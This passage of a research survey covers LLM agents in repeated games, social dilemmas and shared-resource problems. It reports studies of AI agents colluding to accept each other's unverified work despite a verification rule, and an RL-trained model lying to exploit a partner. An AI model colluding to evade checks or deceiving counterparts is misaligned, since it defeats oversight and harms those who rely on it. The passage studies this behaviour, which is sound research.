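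The effect appeared for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lost the game. Only four of the eight models showed it clearly, and one showed the opposite. It also depended on how likely the move was beforehand. Moves that a model would not have chosen became more likely, while moves it was about to choose became less likely, though the model would still have repeated 38% of those if it always picked the most likely token. In checkpoints from one model's training, the effect was present before any instruction tuning, and later preference training removed most of it. All eight models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, so these results are evidence for the mechanism but only weak evidence of its strength in larger agents.

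*Playing games with Large language models* (Vidler and Walsh, 2025) describes a repeated game in which a habit lowered both players' payoffs. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played 1,000 rounds of rock–paper–scissors with the history of play in their prompts. A win earned 1 point, and a tie or a loss earned nothing. Under one prompt, the share of rock rose from 77% in the first 100 rounds to 89% afterwards, and ties rose from 72% to 81%. The players finished with 92 and 104 points, while two players choosing at random would expect about 333 each.

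Two players who independently choose rock 89% of the time and paper otherwise will tie in about 80% of rounds. This is enough to explain the ties, and it is simpler than Vidler and Walsh's suggestion that the agents were trying to avoid losses. The pattern isn't an equilibrium, since a player who switched to paper would win almost nine rounds in ten. Under two other prompts, play shifted towards paper and the share of ties hardly changed, so a growing history doesn't always strengthen an agent's initial habit.

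### How the history is presented

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) compared eight ways of presenting the same history. Eighteen agents running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, acted as drivers and chose a route in each of 40 rounds. The first network has two routes, and a driver's cost on either one is 210 plus 10 for every driver on that route. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and every driver has a cost of 300.

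The second network adds a free bridge that joins the congested part of one route to the congested part of the other. A driver who takes the bridge replaces a fixed charge of 210 with a congestion charge of at most 180, so the bridge is cheaper whatever the others do. In equilibrium all 18 drivers take it, and each pays 360. They would each pay 300 if they ignored the bridge and split evenly between the two routes. This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road leaves every driver worse off, and it has the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

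The histories differed in three ways. Agents saw either a summary of past rounds or the full transcript, including their own earlier reasoning. They saw either their payoffs or their regret, which here means how much more they would have earned on the best route in that round. They also saw either everyone's route choices or only their own. The table gives the average number of drivers on the bridge route.

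| History shows | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's routes | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoffs and own route only | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret and everyone's routes | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret and own route only | 17.52 | 17.71 |

Summaries, regret and less information about the other drivers all brought play closer to the equilibrium of 18. Agents that saw summaries or only their own routes also generally changed route less often. Regret probably had this effect because it is calculated with the other drivers' routes held fixed, so it always favours the bridge.

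Whether steadier play improved payoffs depended on the network. In the first network, summaries raised payoffs considerably. Agents with full transcripts often considered only the latest round, and only about 15% of drivers took the less crowded route, compared with about 40% under summaries. If those splits stayed constant, the average driver would pay about 344 with full transcripts and 304 with summaries. In the network with the bridge, summaries generally lowered payoffs because they led more drivers to the costly equilibrium. Choosing the history format that gives the most stable play could therefore make a bad outcome more likely. The study covers a single older model and one type of game, so the ranking of formats may not hold for other agents.

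### Messages before each move

Messages add another kind of text to the record. In the experiment by Lorè and colleagues, each agent could send its partner one sentence before every move. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because sending them doesn't change the payoffs or commit anyone to a move. The agents ran on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Falcon and Qwen families. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt, Harmony and Snowdrift. In Snowdrift, each player does best by defecting against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. The prompts presented each game either neutrally or as a business, environmental, social, team or international-relations problem. For each combination of model, game and framing, 100 pairs played with messages and 100 without, for a total of 19,200 ten-round games.

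The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages lowered this rate from 63.8% to 18.9% overall, but the effect varied widely between models. Without messages, Qwen switched 94.4% of the time and Granite 91.7%, and messages lowered these rates by 83.2 and 73.5 percentage points. The reductions for Gemma and Falcon were only 14.5 and 8.3 points. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, 71 became significantly steadier with messages and five became less steady, all five with social or team framings.

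The steadier play was also better on average. Action A is the cooperative choice in these games, and the share of rounds in which both agents chose it rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Payoffs rose by 0.40 to 1.04 points per agent per round, on a scale from 0 to 5. This makes sense given how the agents played without messages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two agents that switch in step between A and B average 2 points, while two that always play A earn 3. A lower switching rate alone does not show that play improved, because a pair that defects in every round never switches.

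To find out how messages steady an agent, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. If $p_t$ is the probability that the agent plays A in round $t$, then two independent draws from neighbouring rounds differ with probability

$$(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 + p_t(1-p_t) + p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1}).$$

The squared term measures how far the agent's policy moves between rounds, and the rest measures how undecided the agent is within each round. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered this probability by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, mostly by making the agent less undecided. Irrelevant text lowered it by 7.4 points, so some of the effect doesn't depend on what the partner says. But the same irrelevant text raised the probability by 8.2 points when the prompt presented that text as the partner's message.

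For Granite, messages had a very large effect over whole games, but the latest message made almost no difference. Lorè and colleagues think the effect probably builds up through earlier messages and the play that follows them. This fits a loop in which a message changes one action, and that action becomes part of the history behind later ones.

The effect of a message also depended on that history. Compared with a message about mutual benefit, a self-interested message made Gemma 11.9 percentage points more likely to switch after its partner had played A, but 24.3 points less likely after its partner had played B.

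### Collusion that outlasts its reward

The payoff table stays the same throughout the cheap-talk games, so it's hard to tell how much the history contributes on its own. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) separates the effect of history from that of the payoffs by letting a pattern form under a reward and then removing the reward.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check whether a Python function meets its specification. They then exchange messages and decide whether to accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log, a record of every tool call. Logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so the agents can follow the rule only by rejecting. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches the true quality of its partner's work, and accepting usually earns more than rejecting.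 An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept, which benefits the pair but leaves anyone who relies on the check unprotected.

Cahyono ran the experiment with GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. For each model, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs when both agents had accepted for the second time, then resumed each history several times, usually for five episodes, with one thing changed. Replacing an agent meant wiping its memory. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

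| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs, no reward at any point | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Reward continues, unexplained penalty for accepting | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Reward continues, penalty with audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
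| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops, past chat removed | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward stops, private reflections removed | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts removed | 26 | 99 | 100 |

New pairs without a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the pattern. Once formed, the pattern mostly survived without the reward, even when each episode began with a notice that payment had ended. Accepting then earned nothing, so this part of the result concerns repetition rather than payoffs.

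Agents also kept accepting work when doing so no longer earned more points than rejecting it. The penalty took away 10 points for each acceptance without the complete log, so accepting correct work earned the same as rejecting it, and accepting faulty work earned 20 points less. Without an explanation, the penalty had no significant effect. An audit message that named the violation worked well for GPT-6-Luna but much less well for the other two models.

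Wiping both memories ended the collusion in every history, but deleting only part of them often failed. Removing the past chat was enough to stop GPT-6-Luna, while DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part was missing. For Gemini, the result depended on how the collusion had begun. Without the chat, pairs that had explicitly agreed to relax the rule still colluded in 96% of episodes, compared with 22% for pairs that had drifted into it. This may be because the agreement was also written down elsewhere in their memories.

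Two further tests suggest that the agents weren't simply copying their latest verdicts. In one, Cahyono cut off the histories before the first joint acceptance, leaving mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. The agents then accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so a record of rejections did not stop them from adapting.

The other test, a small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, varied how many recent episodes the agents could remember after the reward stopped. With a memory of two episodes, collusion ended at once. With five, it continued in 24% of the first five episodes and none of the next five, by which time the rewarded episodes had dropped out of memory. With the full history, it stayed at 72% throughout. GPT-6-Luna seems to have needed a record of acceptance being rewarded to keep colluding. If it had only been copying its past behavior,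 the unrewarded episodes of collusion would have been enough to sustain the pattern.

When one agent was replaced and the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so the pair no longer colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that it had a new partner made no difference.

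When the reward continued, collusion often returned. It formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run in both conditions. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which a different model was brought in.

Cahyono also removed the cause by telling the agents they could now send complete logs, and then gave Bob faulty work. Colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories never accepted it. This shows that the old habit did not stop agents from using better evidence when they had it, but not whether they would have insisted on a complete log if their partner had sent only a summary.

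The word "collusion" may overstate how much the agents conspired. In a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and threatened to penalize the partner if it had not. The agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work in those episodes, but none lied to protect its partner. They had apparently come to treat a summary as good enough. How much collusion persisted also varied with the task. When GPT-6-Luna pairs answered database questions instead of checking code, collusion fell to 1 episode in 25 once they were told that the reward had stopped.

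### Settling on a partner too early

A record can also preserve a bad pattern because it lacks evidence about the alternatives. An agent that stops trying an option gets no new evidence about it, so it may never discover an early mistake. In the stag hunt, an agent that has settled on hare doesn't learn how its partner would respond if it started hunting stag.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, tested this in a delegation task. For 50 rounds, an agent passed arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The agent could see how often it had chosen each peer and how well each had done. After one try each, the worse peer has the better record with probability $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, so a sensible agent should keep testing both for a while. Agents running Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to commit to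 one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs they chose the worse one. Over 50 rounds, an agent that always chooses the worse peer gets 5 fewer correct answers on average than one that always chooses the better peer.

The same thing happened in a larger system with GPT-5 and three much smaller models, even though the agents were told to balance trying new peers against using good ones. While answering difficult science questions, GPT-5 consulted one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, in 294 of 297 interactions. In another task, ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B each held different passages of text, and different copies held the useful ones each time. Here the prompted agents did worse than agents that chose peers at random.

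These results concern payoffs, because Choi and colleagues measured both task performance and regret, here the loss compared with consulting the best peer in each round. They improved both with an algorithm that scores each peer by its estimated usefulness plus a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger when the agent has less relevant evidence about that peer. They also proved that expected regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$ if an agent tries each peer once and then always picks the one with the best average. Under their assumptions, their algorithm's expected regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

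### Where long conversations end up

Conversations can also settle into a pattern when there are no payoffs. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started out similar to other models' conversations but moved towards a region specific to that model. This also happened when the agents had no assigned side, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

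When two different models debated, each usually ended somewhere between its own end region and its partner's. Ko and Geiping measured this pull on a scale from 0, where a model ends up where it would with a copy of itself, to 1, where it moves all the way to its partner's usual end point. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, was pulled least on average (0.27), and GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was pulled most (0.67). Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku tends to do.

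Ko and Geiping also describe a more extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly stronger version of its partner's tone, so a small initial tendency grows with every turn.

These studies measure style and stated opinions, so they don't show whether the agents would reach good or bad outcomes in a game. Agents can also become more alike in style without changing their opinions. Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive stance throughout its debates with other models, even where its responses became similar to its partner's in other ways.

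## Public goods and shared resources

In a *public goods game*, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor and everyone gets an equal share, including members who paid nothing. If $N$ players start with $e$ tokens each and player $i$ contributes $c_i$, its payoff is

$$\pi_i = e - c_i + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j,$$

where the multiplier $\alpha$ lies between 1 and $N$. With five players, five tokens each and a multiplier of 1.5, a contributed token earns the group 1.5 tokens but its contributor only 0.3. Contributing nothing is therefore the best choice in a single round, whatever the others do. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 5 tokens, and if everyone contributes everything, each ends with 7.5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with more players and intermediate choices. It is harder to police than the two-player game,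 because a player who punishes a free-rider by contributing less also hurts everyone else.

With a *renewable common resource*, such as a fishery, the players take from a stock that regrows. In the standard logistic model, a stock $S$ with capacity $K$ and regeneration rate $r$ regrows in each round by

$$rS\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right).$$

Regrowth is zero when the stock is empty or full. It peaks at $S = K/2$, where it equals $rK/4$, the most a group can take every round indefinitely. With $K = 60$ and $r = 0.611$, a stock of 30 regrows by 9.2, a stock of 20 by 8.1 and a stock of 10 by 5.1. If a group keeps taking slightly too much, the stock shrinks slowly at first and then faster. Because an empty stock doesn't regrow, a bad outcome can last even if the agents later become more careful.

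### GovSim and later versions

Much of the work on language models and shared resources builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Its agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how they alternate between deciding how much to take and discussing the situation, for up to 12 simulated months or until the resource collapses. Only a small fraction of the models originally tested sustained the resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures occurred because the agents could not reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much.

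In a fishing game, newer models do better than older ones only when fish are plentiful. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in groups of five. The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven fish per round and drops out for good if it falls short and has no savings left.

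A full lake with a capacity of 100 can supply 50 fish per round, and the group needs only 35. Yet groups that could talk but not make binding rules got through 12 rounds without anyone starving in only 52.5% of runs. At a capacity of 65, which provided just enough fish for the whole run, the success rate was 5%. At 56, no group succeeded, and an average of 0.45 agents survived, although the lake could still have fed four. Allowing the agents to pass binding laws raised the success rate to 75% at a capacity of 100 but barely changed it at the two smaller capacities.

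Agents that cannot talk have an additional problem if they all reason alike. Copies of one model tend to make the same prediction about the others and respond to it in the same way, so if each expects the others to hold back, they may all take more. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of reasoning in a version of GovSim without communication. When agents predicted what the others would do and responded to that prediction, the group's total gain was 207. It was 400 when each agent instead worked out a division of the resource from the shared situation and took the share that fitted its assigned role.

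### Draining a shared energy reserve

GovSim shows that groups often deplete a resource, but not whether self-interested agents with good foresight would do the same. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed an energy experiment to answer this question. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 act as households that produce surplus electricity during the day but need more than that surplus at night. Each household has a surplus of 7.25 kWh and a night demand of 10 kWh, which leaves a gap of 2.75 kWh per household, or 11 kWh for the group. Each household can switch off 3 kWh of its night demand.

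The households can fill the gap from a shared reserve, which has a capacity of 60 kWh and starts at 30 kWh, its most productive level. Each round, an agent decides how much surplus to store in its own battery, how much to contribute to the reserve, how much to request from it, and how much demand to switch off. If requests exceed the reserve, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price. The agents cannot communicate. Their prompt includes a warning that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve it and no mention that the run lasts 24 rounds.

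Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand fixed, varied the regeneration rate, and ran each model ten times per condition. They describe each condition by the ratio of the group's demand to the reserve's peak regrowth. Their main measure, the *reserve gap*, is the average shortfall below the most productive level, as a fraction of that level. A gap of 0.5 means the reserve was on average at half its most productive level. The table also gives the gaps they calculated for self-interested users with two discount factors.

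| | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Self-interested users, $\delta = 0.90$ | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Self-interested users, $\delta = 0.95$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Serious depletion begins once demand exceeds peak regrowth. When demand was 1.1 times peak regrowth, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 8 and 12. At 1.2 times, it did so between rounds 5 and 7, and 29 of 30 runs practically emptied the reserve. The GPT groups requested only 4% more than peak regrowth over the first 12 rounds, but they still emptied the reserve in every run, around round 20 on average.

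At a ratio of 1.2, the group's demand exceeds peak regrowth by 1.83 kWh per round, so the households could have kept the reserve roughly stable if each had switched off only about 0.46 kWh of its 3 kWh of flexible demand. Once the reserve is empty, each household has to cover the full 2.75 kWh in every round.

The two benchmarks estimate the best joint outcome and the outcome self-interest would produce. Both count a kWh bought from the grid as twice as costly as a kWh of demand switched off. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four households to minimise their total discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.95, the planner keeps the reserve at or above its most productive level in every condition in the table, so the depletion was avoidable. In the second, each household minimises only its own cost. To find the second outcome, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues started with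 a few candidate policies, calculated how self-interested households would choose among them, searched for a policy that would leave one household better off, and added it to the list. They repeated this until the search found no policy that would improve a household's result by more than about 5%.

As the first section noted, selfish households with a discount factor of 0.95 also preserve the reserve. They need no threat of punishment to do so, because each household will need the reserve later and bears part of the damage from its own overuse. The models' depletion of the reserve is therefore a failure of foresight, not the equilibrium of patient players. The models' gaps at ratios of 1.1 and 1.2 resemble those of selfish users with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92.

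However, impatience alone doesn't describe the models well. In another condition, the reserve regrew faster and demand rose to 16.2 kWh, which kept the ratio at 1.2. Selfish users with a discount factor of 0.90 had a gap of only 0.193, but the models' gaps rose to between 0.63 and 0.72. So the same models look much more impatient here than in the main experiment. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that limited planning, a poor understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each produce the pattern.

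The runs are also too short to show most of the damage. Holding the reserve at 30 kWh for 24 rounds at a ratio of 1.2 would require switching off roughly 44 kWh of demand, which is counted in the benchmarks as equivalent to buying 22 kWh from the grid. The groups that drained the reserve bought 17 to 40 kWh on average, in addition to any demand they switched off. The agents didn't know the run would end at round 24; if they had, they might therefore have had good reason to use up the reserve. Nearly all the grid purchases came in the second half of the run, so the losses would have continued in a longer one.

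Of the three models, only Gemini benefited from more reasoning. At a ratio of 1.2, a higher reasoning setting cut its gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not significantly change GPT's or Grok's.

### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

In public goods games, more reasoning might even be harmful, since a model that works out the single-round incentives will find that it earns the most by contributing nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this by having seven copies of a model play together for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and joins one of two groups, each with its own pool and a multiplier of 1.6. In one group, members can spend up to 20 further tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the recipient. Each agent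 earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes fully and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes. The agents could not communicate, and the prompts did not give them a goal.

In the table, an agent counts as a free-rider in any round where it contributes 5 tokens or fewer. Asterisks mark results from a single run. The other results are averages of five runs.

| Model | Mean contribution | Free-riders | Payoff per round |
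|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0% | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0% | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high effort* | 12.57 | 29.5% | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 0% | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 7.2% | 43.71 |
| o1-preview* | 9.24 | 51.4% | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.3% | 39.83 |

The five rows for reasoning models have the lowest contributions. Agents in the o1-mini groups gradually stopped contributing and often cited the single-round incentive to free-ride. The groups running o3-mini at low and medium effort mostly kept contributing about the same amount, regardless of results.

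The comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, though, because it is between different models. Within o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort but payoffs fell, probably because of punishment. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so a mean contribution of 12.57 would give each agent about 47.5 tokens without punishment. The high-effort group earned 36.95, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o had the highest payoff despite contributing less than Llama, because its agents almost never punished.

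Whether newer models still free-ride depends mostly on the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models on ten cooperation games, including three public goods games and a commons dilemma, but without a sanctioning option like the one above. Averaged over these games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5.4 48.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. Claude's Sonnet and Opus models, versions 4.5 and 4.6, ranged from 69.0% to 71.5%. These rates are not fully comparable, because many of the larger models played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played against each other.

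Comparing the same model with and without extra reasoning is more informative, but the results conflict. In Affonso's data, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time normally and 26.5% with extended thinking, and Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rates with and without it differed by half a percentage point. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found that asking Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to reason step by step lowered its cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by 99 percentage points.

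Reasoning can also help a group at the expense of some of its members. In the harshest of Rehm's fisheries, where groups could pass laws, extended reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. The group had reduced its membership in all 11 of the runs without starvation. Reasoning therefore doesn't always lead to free-riding, although some reasoning models free-ride consistently.

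The option to punish has not reliably increased cooperation among other models either. It raises contributions in human experiments, but in Bin Tareaf's groups of four it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. The models that spent the most on punishment had the largest declines. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also reports no gain in cooperation from punishment at any model size, and that punished free-riders retaliated against the cooperators who had punished them. It treats this as a secondary finding that needs replication.

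### Which groups improve and which stay the same

Averages over a whole game can hide whether a group is improving. *When Agents Lie* reports payoffs for each of ten rounds, for groups of five copies of the same model (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama-4-Maverick). In each round, the agents plan privately, announce an action, act, and then rate how much they trust each other. The table shows payoffs in the first and last rounds, averaged over 20 groups for each model and game.

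| Game | Payoff if all cooperate | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 7.50 | 5.12 → 5.03 | 5.00 → 6.07 | 5.99 → 5.21 |
| Fishing | 3.00 | 0.28 → 0.89 | 0.00 → 1.34 | 2.27 → 2.06 |
| Weakest Link | 5.00 | 0.38 → 0.64 | 5.00 → 5.00 | 2.08 → 2.65 |

The public goods game uses the five-player payoffs from the start of this section, so the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. GPT's contributions reached 1 token out of 5 in the second round and then fell to almost nothing. Claude's rose from nothing to about 2.1 tokens and were still rising when the game ended. Llama's fell from 2.0 to 0.4.

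Honesty did not determine which groups improved. GPT and Claude agents both broke nearly all their announced commitments in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last. By the last round, the GPT agents were mostly announcing that they would contribute almost nothing, and then doing so.

In the fishing game, the lake yields nothing if the five agents try to catch more than 15 fish in total. Unlike the energy reserve, the lake resets every round. The low payoffs for GPT and Claude are consistent with frequent overfishing. Llama's payoffs stayed close to 2, which suggests that its agents usually caught about two fish each and left a third of the safe catch in the lake. That pattern is steady but not an equilibrium, since one agent could raise its catch to five without causing a collapse.

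In Weakest Link, each player's payoff is three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort, with efforts from 0 to 5. If everyone chooses the same effort, nobody gains by changing alone, so a group can get stuck at any level. Claude's groups chose the maximum in every round. GPT's groups averaged between 0.38 and 0.80 throughout, although they had nothing to gain from free-riding. Yet in the Diner's Dilemma from the first section, Claude's agents ordered the expensive dish in nearly every round, while Llama's kept ordering the cheap one, even though they usually announced the opposite. A model's success in one social dilemma therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

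Cooperation lasted in many of Bin Tareaf's public goods groups as well. Of 11 small open-weight models, seven contributed more in the tenth round than in the first, three contributed the same and one contributed less. Gemma 2 9B increased its contribution from 50% of its tokens to 99%. People typically start by contributing about half and fall to around 15%. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated more than half the time in the final round, even though the prompt stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round, then always defected in the tenth.

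Cooperation that lasts through a whole game can still depend on details unrelated to incentives. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points.

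## How training and imitation favour self-interested agents

In the experiments described so far, each agent kept the same model and instructions throughout. Over longer periods, both can change. Developers train models further on the rewards the models earn, and users drop agents that do badly and copy ones that do well. Either process can turn a mixed population into one where almost all agents defect, even if nobody wants this.

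### Learning against a partner that is also learning

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent plays many games, and a program adjusts its weights to make the more rewarding actions more likely. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, describe what happens when two agents do this independently. Each is a *naive learner*, whose update treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two agents' parameters and $V^1$ is the first agent's expected discounted payoff, its update is

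$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V^1(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The calculation holds $\theta_2$ constant, although the other agent's parameters are changing too.

The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma show why this leads to defection. If an agent cooperates with probability $p$ and its partner with probability $q$, the agent's expected score per round is $1 - p + 4q - pq$, so cooperating rather than defecting lowers its expected score by $1 + q$. It can recover this loss only if the partner responds. Suppose cooperating raises the partner's probability of cooperating in the next round by $r$, and neither agent reacts to anything else. The future gain is then $\delta r(4 - p)$. With $\delta = 0.9$ and both agents cooperating half the time, the loss is 1.5 and the gain is $3.15r$, so cooperating raises the agent's total score only if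 $r$ exceeds about 0.48. Agents that start out choosing almost at random have an $r$ near 0, so both learn to defect.

Naive learners could escape mutual defection by learning to punish a partner that defects, which would give the partner a reason to cooperate. But punishing helps mostly by changing the partner's later training, and a naive update leaves out that effect. Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners usually ended in mutual defection even when they could calculate the gradient exactly.

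Language models might avoid this because they start with cooperative habits from earlier training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against itself for ten rounds per game. Training made an action more likely if it led to a better result than in other games with the same random events.

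The three games were:

- **The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma**, with the payoffs used in the first section. The prompt called the actions A and B and did not name the game.
- **Split No-Comm**, in which two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both know the values. Each agent proposes how many items to keep, and if the two ask for more than there are, they share them in proportion to their proposals.
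- **Trust-and-Split**, in which two agents divide ten coins. Each has a private rock–paper–scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends a message before making its proposal.

If both agents in Trust-and-Split ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per agent. If the agent with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets 100 points and the average is 50. Each agent has the winning hand half the time on average, so both would gain from always giving the coins to whoever values them more.

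Training brought every model to the greedy outcome in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the other games, the Qwen models briefly did better before collapsing to greedy play, while Llama and Gemma went straight from poor play to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands. This gave them the information they needed to cooperate but no reason to do so, and both then asked for all the coins.

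A trained agent can also exploit a much larger model. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B in Trust-and-Split against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to earn more than its opponent, by a growing margin. Without being told to deceive, it learned to sometimes claim that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and gave up coins. In the conversations that Piche and colleagues examined, the larger model's reasoning covered arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was lying. More reasoning might have exposed such a simple lie. A single training run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had a similar result.

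### Training agents to reciprocate

Foerster and colleagues addressed this by adding a term for how an agent's behaviour affects its partner's next update. Two agents trained this way learned tit-for-tat. However, the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes the method impractical for language models.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper way. Their method uses *advantages*, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent's average result from the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

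$$A^1_t + \beta\delta\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \delta^{\,t-k} A^1_k.$$

The sum measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones. $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage in the current round, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. The term makes actions that help the partner more likely when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the partner more likely when the agent has been doing badly.

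The product of the two agents' advantages comes from assuming that the partner tends to choose actions that bring it high reward. If one of the partner's actions benefited the agent, the agent gains if the partner repeats it. The agent can encourage this by benefiting the partner afterwards, so that the partner's earlier action leads to high reward.

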